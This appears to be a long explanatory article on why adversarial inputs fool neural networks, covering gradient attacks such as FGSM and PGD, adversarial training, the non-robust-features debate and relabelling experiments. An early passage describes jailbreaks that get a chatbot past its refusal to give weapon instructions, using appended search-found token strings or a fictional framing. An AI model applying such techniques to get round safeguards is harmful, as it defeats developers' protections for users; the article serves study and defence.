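# Do adversarial inputs work through meaningful concepts or through features no human would name?

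## What adversarial inputs are and what makes a feature meaningful

An adversarial input is an image, text or other input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Research on the subject grew rapidly from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could make an image classifier mislabel pictures it had labelled correctly. Attackers have since found equivalents for language models, usually to get answers that developers trained the models to refuse. Researchers still disagree about why such inputs work, and much of the disagreement is about whether an attack changes something a person could point to, such as the amount of fur in a picture, or a pattern that has no name.

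The best-known example is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added faint noise to the original and gave the result to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. GoogLeNet had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence, but it labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the overview *Adversarial Examples* (2018), and a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that the noise is too weak for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store, and that people find no meaningful structure in it even when it is magnified.

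An attack on a language model, usually called a jailbreak, looks different. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to build a weapon, and the chatbot declines. The user sends the request again, followed by a few dozen word fragments and punctuation marks that a search program picked by trial and error, and the chatbot starts writing instructions. Other jailbreaks are readable, such as one that presents the same request as a scene from a novel.

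Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", concedes that the field has no agreed definition. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he prefers one that covers any input an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. This definition sets no limit on the size of the change, and it measures mistakes against correct behaviour, not against what people perceive. He even counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". A jailbreak also fits, though it is neither small nor invisible, because correct behaviour for a chatbot presumably includes the refusals its developers trained into it.

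### How an attack on an image works

A classifier takes in pixel values and gives out a probability for each label. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low probability. The tool for this is the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up a little. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient for the pixels instead. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved every pixel value by the same small amount, each in whichever direction raises the loss:

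$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss and $\eta$ the change to the image.

A linear model shows how a slight change to every pixel can have a large effect. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.01$, the total moves by about 10.5, whereas random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. This explains how a tiny attack can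 work but leaves open what the weights respond to, which is the subject of most of the later debate.

Researchers usually fix a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which caps how much any pixel value may change. A common choice is 8/255, which allows a change of at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The cap is a convenience, because having people label every attacked image would be slow and expensive. Researchers instead stay close to a photograph whose label they know and assume that the label still holds. Goodfellow calls this a toy game that is useful for basic research but doesn't represent real attacks. The assumption can also fail. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had people label attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The volunteers scored around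 90%, because the attack had changed what roughly a tenth of the images showed and the original labels no longer fit. When a model's answer on one of those images is counted as an error, the model is arguably not wrong.

The standard attack within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field:

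$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

$L$ is again the loss and $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker then repeats both operations. In their hardest test on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of size 2 with a total budget of 8. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that answer.

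The main defence builds the attack into training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the worst allowed change $\delta$ for each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. This procedure, called adversarial training, lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it got 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. Results have improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard gets 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack, with $\delta$ limited to 8/255. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% on unaltered images.

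Training on attacked images protects a network much better than training on images with random noise. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The errors come from changing the image in particular directions, which random noise almost never does.

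Attacks also transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model often fools another. The second model often has what *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) would class as a distinct architecture. Elsayed and colleagues list cases where it had a different training set or even a different learning algorithm, as when an attack on a neural network also misleads a decision tree. Transfer is partial, though, and depends on the pair of models. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 50.0% accurate against seven-step attacks made on itself and 64.2% accurate against those made on an independently trained copy. Attacks made on an ordinarily trained copy barely lowered its accuracy (86.0%). Any theory of adversarial inputs has to explain transfer. If an attack exploited an accident of one network's training, it is hard to see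 why it should work on a second network without that accident.

### Reading a model's activations

As an input passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, often several thousand of them. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a way of changing all the numbers together. There is good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions. In word embeddings, which assign each word a list of numbers, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this result as its standard illustration. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes the same idea using pairs of words. The step from "women" to "men" is roughly the same as the step from "queen"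 to "king", so one direction represents gender in both pairs.

On this picture, an activation $h$ is approximately a sum, $h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$, where each $v_i$ is the direction for one feature and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the counterexamples to this picture and the evidence for it, including a direction that controls whether a language model refuses a request. It concludes that the linear picture is a useful approximation but not a universal law.

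A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To build one for "the output will be in French", a researcher records activations from many texts, marks which ones led to French output, and fits a weight to each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. In reviewing earlier work, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that the model may still not use it, and that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which answer. A stricter test is to remove the direction defined by the weights from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

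With a probe, the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list, normally much longer than the activation itself. It does so by minimising

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $z$ holds the amounts of each entry and $D(z)$ is the activation rebuilt from them. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand one penalises large amounts and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. An SAE might, for example, rewrite the 4,096 numbers that a model produces at the word "Paris" as 6.1 times entry 812 plus 3.4 times entry 20,077, with a small remainder. A researcher then collects the texts on which entry 812 is strongest, sees that they all mention capital cities, and writes "capital city" next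 to it. The SAE supplies the direction, and the name is a human guess about it.

### Three senses of "meaningful"

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature most broadly, as any function that turns an input into a number. Examples include how furry an image is and the sum of every third pixel. Elhage and colleagues thought this too loose, but they also hesitated to admit only properties that people understand, because a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might find a useful chemical structure that means nothing to us at first. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. Barez and colleagues use even the word "concept" for things with no human description. It is less confusing to use "feature"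 as Ilyas and colleagues do and to keep "concept" for a feature that people can recognise and name.

A feature can be "meaningful" in three senses. It is *predictive* if it correlates with the correct label in real data. It is *recognisable* if people who look at it can tell what it is. It is *separable* if it has its own direction in the model's activations, which a researcher can measure, and changing the activations along that direction changes the output in the expected way. People who argue about whether attacks are meaningful often have different senses in mind.

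A feature can be predictive without being recognisable, as an invented example shows. An animal shelter trains a classifier to tell its cats from its dogs. The staff photograph dogs in the yard with an old phone and cats indoors with a new one, and the old phone leaves a faint checkerboard in every picture, one brightness level deep. The checkerboard predicts "dog" very well, including in next month's photographs, as long as the staff keep using the old phone for dogs. No one can see it, and enlarged it looks like noise. Whether it is separable depends on the network, which may represent it with its own direction or blend it with the direction for grass. An attacker who removes the checkerboard from a dog's picture could change the classifier's answer to "cat" without changing any pixel by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. Most people would call that change meaningless, but a statistician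 who had only the shelter's data would not, because the checkerboard predicts the label.

Now suppose the shelter puts red collars on animals of both kinds at random. Anyone can see and name this feature, and a probe may well find it in the model's activations. But a collar doesn't help predict the label, and deleting its direction from the activations doesn't change the model's answers, so the feature plays no part in the decision.

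Real models have features like the checkerboard. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with 1.6% error. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range, in directions set by the classifier's weights, raised the error to 99%. Those weights separate the digits very well, but the pattern they produce does not look related to 3s and 7s. Other attacks resemble the class they target. Elsayed and colleagues describe a sticker that looks somewhat like a toaster and makes classifiers output "toaster" from many viewpoints.

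### Four candidate accounts

In the *useful non-robust features* account, from Ilyas and colleagues, attacks reverse patterns that predict the label but that a small change can flip, like the checkerboard. In the *adversarial bugs* account, an attack exploits a flaw in one trained network and carries no predictive pattern. In the *interference* account, networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so an attack can slightly shift many unrelated concepts whose directions overlap and produce a false reading of one. Gorton and Lewis defend a version of this account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), as do Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). In the *direct use of nameable concepts* account, the attack adds or hides something a person could describe, such as the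 toaster's outline or a jailbreak's fictional setting.

These accounts can all be true of different attacks. Ilyas and colleagues say their findings leave room for other causes, and they cite attacks by Nakkiran that do not rely on non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that interference is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis think interference may be the primary cause, though they acknowledge that their experiments do not show it is the only one. Two accounts can also fit the same attack. Removing the shelter's checkerboard takes away a predictive pattern, and if the network has blended that pattern with its direction for grass, the edit also distorts its measure of how much grass is in the picture.

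## The case for useful features that people cannot see

The shelter's checkerboard is a made-up example, but Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that ordinary photograph collections contain many patterns like it. If so, an attacker changes patterns that really do help the classifier predict the label. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

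Ilyas and colleagues found that a new network can learn a good deal about real pictures from the noise that an attacker adds. Many earlier explanations treated attacks as accidents of overfitting or as a side effect of high-dimensional spaces. If attacks were only quirks of one overfitted network, a new network could not learn anything about real pictures from the noise.

### Useful, robust and non-robust

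The definitions assume two classes, with label $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, and a feature $f$ rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

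$\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to the image $x$, and taking the infimum means using, for each image, the change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the correct label. A useful non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the robust condition even with $\gamma = 0$. Under attack, its correlation with the label turns negative, so it counts towards the wrong class.

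A classifier in this framework predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not it is robust. The definitions also don't mention people. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but they infer the incomprehensibility from the brittleness, and a separate experiment would have to test that inference.

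Suppose an input consists of 1,600 numbers. Each averages 0.05 when the label is +1 and −0.05 when it is −1, and varies around that average independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one number matches the label only 52% of the time. The sum of all 1,600 averages 80 when the label is +1 and −80 when it is −1, with a standard deviation of 40, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.1 against the label, a tenth of its standard deviation, the sum averages −80 when the label is +1 and 80 when it is −1, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

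No single coordinate here is worth naming, because each is nearly pure noise and only the total is predictive. A list of the classifier's 1,600 equal weights would accurately describe what it uses but would explain little to a person.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out how much an attack costs any feature of this linear kind. If $f(x) = a^\top x / \|a\|_\Sigma$, then

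$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The left-hand side is the feature's robust usefulness. On the right, $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over both classes together, and $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a change of size one can shift that sum. When the budget caps each coordinate separately, $\|a\|_*$ is the total of the absolute weights. In the example, that total is 1,600 and the standard deviation is about 89.4, which is larger than the 40 within each class because it includes the gap between them. Usefulness is 80/89.4, or 0.89. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ subtracts 1.79 and leaves −0.89. A budget of 0.05 would bring it to exactly zero, and adding coordinates makes the classifier more accurate without raising this threshold.

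Goh applied the formula to the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10, using as features the directions found by a standard matrix decomposition of the data. The directions that represent fine detail were less useful and less robust than the coarse ones. No single direction was both useful and non-robust, so Goh had to build such a feature by adding up many fragile, weakly predictive directions, much like the 1,600 numbers.

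### Rebuilding pictures from what a robust network uses

If vulnerability comes from features in the data, removing those features should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. No one can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter.

Take a training picture $x$ of a ship. The researchers choose another training picture at random, say of a cat, and adjust its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it responds to the ship:

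$$\min_{x_r} \; \| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the activations of that layer and $x_r$ is the rebuilt picture. On CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps per picture. The result goes into a new training set with the label "ship". Features that the robust network ignores should mostly keep the values they had in the cat picture. Because the researchers chose the starting pictures without regard to the label, those values no longer predict it.

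They then trained a network on the rebuilt pictures with ordinary training, without attacks, and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The budgets here limit the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes), not the change to each pixel separately.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered test images | Attack, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Attack, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
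|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

A network trained without attacked images got nearly half the attacked test images right, and the control shows that rebuilding the training images doesn't produce this robustness by itself. The network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Some of that gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and real images, since a network trained on rebuilt images reached 62.5% accuracy under the weaker attack when the test images were rebuilt too.

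The rebuilt pictures may pass on the robust network's behavior, as in distillation, where a new network learns to imitate an old one. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, but they got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, which makes it unlikely that the pictures simply encode the old network's weights. Even so, the experiment mainly shows that robustness depends on the training data, not that the discarded features could classify anything by themselves.

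### Training on pictures that all look mislabelled

For that, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features should point to the right answer:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each picture $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $t$, either at random or by a fixed rule that turns each class into the next one on the list.
3. Use 100 steps of projected gradient descent to find a nearby picture that the network assigns to the target:

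$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t)$$

4. Label the altered picture $t$, and train a new network from scratch on these pairs alone.
5. Test the new network on untouched pictures with their correct labels.

A person looking through the new training set would see, for example, a clear photograph of a horse labelled "ship", and would conclude that someone had mixed up the labels. Yet the new networks did well on real pictures:

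| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to judge than the Restricted ImageNet ones, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and random guessing is right 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's thousand classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes it uses, so if the test set keeps those proportions, always answering "dog" would score about 58%. But nothing in the altered training sets would lead a network to favour "dog", so this probably doesn't account for the result. To check that they hadn't tuned their settings to one test set, Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on a newer collection of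 CIFAR-10-style pictures, where they scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

The fixed rule is the harder test. To see why, suppose the example with 1,600 numbers had one more number that anyone can see, equal to +5 for one class and −5 for the other. A shift of 0.1 can't reverse it. If the attacker picks target labels at random, the visible number agrees with the new label half the time, so it is useless in training, and the network learns from the sum. Under the fixed rule with two classes, the new label is always the opposite of the old one. The visible number then predicts the new label perfectly, but with the wrong sign, so a network that relies on it will get real test pictures wrong. To score above chance, a network has to learn the invisible sum and give it enough weight to override the visible number.

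Random targets also allow leakage. The attack might slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target class, and a network could learn from that trace because nothing visible contradicts it. Under the fixed rule, the original visible features contradict it strongly. A control that used an adversarially trained network as the attacker's model supports this explanation. The new network labeled 25.2% of real pictures correctly after training with random targets, but only 5.8% after training with fixed targets. In the fixed case it gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had learned the visible features and attached the wrong names to them. When the attack used an ordinary network, training with fixed targets led the new network to give the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time.

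The fixed rule also deals with a loophole that Goh found in the definitions. A robust, useful feature such as furriness can be combined with a fragile pattern unrelated to the label. The mixture can count as useful and non-robust because the fur predicts the label and an attack can flip the pattern, even though neither part is both predictive and fragile. But the attack would flip only the irrelevant pattern, so under the fixed rule a new network would learn to link fur to the wrong class and fail on real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow such mixtures but argued that their results rule them out as the explanation. There was still no definition that excluded them.

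Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and got 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. Attacks that change only a few pixels gave 54.9% and 16.8%, respectively. On handwritten digits, few-pixel attacks with fixed targets gave 0.71%, well below chance, so the model there relied more on the visible digit than on the perturbation.

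In another variant, Kumano and colleagues attacked random noise instead of photographs, so no picture labelled "horse" could have a real horse in the background. Networks trained on the attacked noise reached 28% to 33% accuracy on real handwritten digits but only about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. The researchers suspect that noise is too unlike natural photographs for what the networks learned to carry over. Whether or not they are right, the CIFAR-10 result is evidence against thinking of these perturbations as small self-contained images of the target class that work on any background.

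The experiments show that many, but not necessarily all, perturbations contain useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that the theory does not explain adversarial bugs.

### Why attacks transfer

The transfer of adversarial inputs between networks follows almost directly from this account. Non-robust features are properties of the data, so two networks trained on separate samples of similar photographs will probably both learn them, and a change that reverses a feature for one network will often reverse it for the other.

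To test a further prediction, Ilyas and colleagues made a fixed-target training set by attacking a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained five architectures on it. An architecture that learns well from this set presumably picks up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, so the ResNet-50's attacks should also fool an ordinarily trained network of that architecture more often. Architectures that learned better from the set were fooled more often, including when the researchers counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong answer. But five architectures are few, and one that processes images much as a ResNet-50 does might both learn well from the set and be fooled more often for that reason alone.

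### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also proved results for a simple case with two classes. Each class is a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The clouds have opposite centres, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier outputs the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Because of the $\Sigma^{-1}$, it measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a short step in a direction where the points hardly vary counts as a long one. The limit on the attacker's change, however, is set in ordinary length. The classifier is vulnerable because these two measures differ, and for a given total variance it is least vulnerable when the data spread equally in every direction.

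Suppose a classifier separates two classes of points using two coordinates. The first coordinate averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 250 and is almost always right. If an attacker moves each point's second coordinate 0.2 towards the other class, about a tenth of the distance between the class centres, the classifier is almost always wrong.

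The proofs also describe what adversarial training does here, at least for small budgets. It learns the correct centres but acts as if the data were more spread out than they are:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

The term $1/\lambda$ grows with the attacker's budget. When $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, the weight on the narrow coordinate drops from 250 to 0.94. The classifier then gets about 87% of unaltered points right, down from nearly all of them, and about 81% after the same attack. It is less accurate on unaltered points because it relies much less on the narrow coordinate, which is a very good predictor but easy to move. Ilyas and colleagues note that this loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. In a similar setting, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training doesn't find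 it.

### Why a network can learn from perturbations

A network's weights are built from its training pictures, which helps explain why training on mislabelled pictures works. In a linear classifier whose weights start at zero, each training step adds a little of every picture in class +1 to the weights and subtracts a little of every picture in class −1. The gradient an attacker computes for the pixels is proportional to those weights. So the perturbation is a faint blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted, and a network trained on many such blends can recover the difference between the classes.

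Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of this for networks with one very wide hidden layer. With the simplest loss function, a one-step perturbation $r_n$ of the picture $x_n$ points in the direction

$$r_n \;\parallel\; \frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n$$

where $N$ is the number of training pictures and $T$ the length of training. $\Phi$ is a positive weight that is larger for pictures resembling $x_n$. The remainder $\xi_n$ matters less as the number of pixels and the length of training grow. The proof relies on the fact that in a very wide network each weight hardly moves during training, so nearly all the hidden units that were active for a given input at the start stay active. In the example with 1,600 numbers, the sum in the formula is roughly the same positive amount in every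 coordinate. The perturbation therefore pushes all of them the same way, which is what the attacker did.

With random targets, the wrongly labelled pictures don't drown out the perturbations because the pictures' effects conflict and largely cancel, while the perturbations' effects all point the same way. Kumano and colleagues' earlier paper shows this by splitting the new network's decision into a part learned from the pictures and a part learned from the perturbations. For a test picture that slightly resembles many training pictures, the pictures' part shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and the perturbations' part only to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training pictures, so with enough data the perturbations determine the decision. The exception is a test picture that closely matches a few training pictures and has little in common with the rest. The proof needs training pictures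 that are almost uncorrelated with one another and perturbation budgets much smaller than attackers use. The two-layer paper removes both conditions but requires a very wide network. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves a related result, that a linear classifier can sort perturbations by label when a two-layer network is still close to its random starting weights.

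These theorems explain learning from perturbations but provide little evidence about whether the patterns are meaningless to people. Kumano and colleagues set aside whether the features are robust, and a blend of training pictures may be recognisable. The theory also covers only the pixels themselves, while deep networks build more abstract features that attacks may also exploit.

### Medical scans and unaltered photographs

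In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). They allowed each pixel to change by at most 4/255. Networks trained only on the altered, relabelled images scored well above chance on all five. Balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, was 59.24% on the tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on the chest X-rays (chance is 50%). An adversarially trained network reached 83.68% on the same X-rays, so the non-robust features alone gave nearly the same accuracy there as the robust ones.

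Adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five sets. Accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on the retinal scans. But when Mouton and colleagues degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar faults, the adversarially trained network was more accurate than the ordinary one on every set except the X-rays. On degraded retinal scans it scored 60.90%, compared with 27.72% for the ordinary network. A hospital that changes its scanner might therefore lose more from non-robust features than it had gained from them, though the study used only artificial faults and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Mouton and colleagues also assume, without having asked any radiologists, that a radiologist would see the altered scans as unchanged and mislabelled.

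Non-robust features can apparently mislead a network without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of the photographs, only the ordinary network was right, and on another 4.3%, only the adversarially trained one was. Filtering out fine detail cut the ordinary network's accuracy on the first group from 100% to 23.7%, which fits the idea that it had relied on fine patterns there. On the second group, filtering out less detail raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 31.8%.

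The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The pictures were chosen because the network misclassified them, so its accuracy on them can only improve, and almost any alteration will correct some errors. Cropping 2% off the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 pictures out of the group and 873 new ones in, so the network must have only narrowly misclassified many of them. Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail from misclassified pictures onto other photographs, and the network gave the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. The fine detail seems to mislead the network only in combination with the rest of its own picture, which makes it hard to treat as a feature with a fixed meaning.

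### Faithful or understandable

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. A faithful explanation of the classifier with 1,600 numbers has to include their sum, which people have no word for. An explanation that mentioned only the visible number would be easy to follow but would leave out part of what decides the answer. They also distrust methods that simplify explanations by favouring smooth or familiar-looking patterns, because these hide features that the model uses. They propose changing training so that the model relies on features people can understand in the first place.

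The argument is sound if people really cannot describe non-robust features, which is the same claim the paper's summary introduces with "thus". The shelter's checkerboard is a useful non-robust feature by the paper's definition, but a technician who turned up the contrast could describe it faithfully and clearly in one sentence: "the old phone leaves a checkerboard in the dog pictures." The sum of 1,600 weak numbers has no such description. Whether explanations of real networks can be both faithful and understandable depends on whether the networks' non-robust features are more like the checkerboard or the sum. The relabelling experiments can't settle this, because a network learns equally well from either.

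## Adversarial perturbations that carry no useful feature

The relabelling experiments can work only if the attack adds a predictive pattern to the picture, as standard attacks evidently do. But an attack might also be an adversarial bug, which exploits a flaw in one network and needs no such pattern. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies. Several of the comments discussed adversarial bugs or whether the relabelling experiments prove as much as they seem to.

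### An attack that fools one network but not its copies

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to call a dog an aeroplane. Aeroplane photographs usually have a lot of blue sky in them, so PGD will probably tint the dog slightly blue. The tint is a real feature of aeroplane pictures, and it ends up in the perturbation together with anything that works only on this one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to remove the part that other networks would also respond to. He trained ten more networks of the same design (ResNet18) from different random starting weights, and then searched for a perturbation that minimises

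$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, the $f_i$ are the ten others, $y$ is the correct label and $y_{targ}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The left-hand term falls as $f$ moves towards $y_{targ}$, and the right-hand term falls as the other ten become more confident in $y$. A blue tint would push all eleven networks towards "aeroplane", so it no longer helps the attacker much.

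Nakkiran tested the attacks on a freshly trained network that was not among the ten. He also repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment, in which every picture is labelled as the next class on the list.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the intended wrong answer | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New network gives the same wrong answer | 52.1% | 0.8% |
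| Trained on relabelled images: correct label on real pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Trained on relabelled images: shifted label on real pictures | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack fools its target almost as often as PGD does, but its adversarial examples hardly transfer to other networks. A network trained on them learns only to give the visible objects the wrong labels. With a limit on the perturbation's overall length, the transfer rate was 82.5% for PGD and 1.7% for the new attack.

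Nakkiran calls these adversarial examples "with no features", which is a bit too strong. The right-hand term of his loss rewards making the other ten networks surer of the correct class, so the perturbation may well contain faint dog features that offset any aeroplane features. Those dog features would also lower the 2.5%, because everything in the picture would then point to the original class. Choosing targets at random avoids this problem, since the original class no longer predicts the new label. Jennifer Crawford and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026). Networks trained on Nakkiran-style attacks got 11.3% of real pictures right, about the same as guessing, whereas networks trained on ordinary attacks got 62.0%. This is good evidence that the perturbations contain almost nothing about the target class, though they may contain other features.

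In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had meant to claim that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial inputs, not that all attacks use features. Even a bug-free network can rely on useful patterns that a small change reverses. They also added Nakkiran's images to their earlier comparison of how well attacks transfer with how much a new network can learn from them. The images transferred poorly and a new network learned little from them, which fit the existing trend. They took this as further support for the idea that attacks transfer because networks share features.

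Another part of the reply is less convincing. Engstrom and colleagues note that their fixed-target network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one, and they argue that slight contamination with non-robust features could not have caused this. But when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7%. He used a different kind of perturbation budget and ten steps instead of a hundred, so how strongly the network favors the correct label seems to depend on the settings. Still, 23.7% is more than twice the accuracy expected from guessing.

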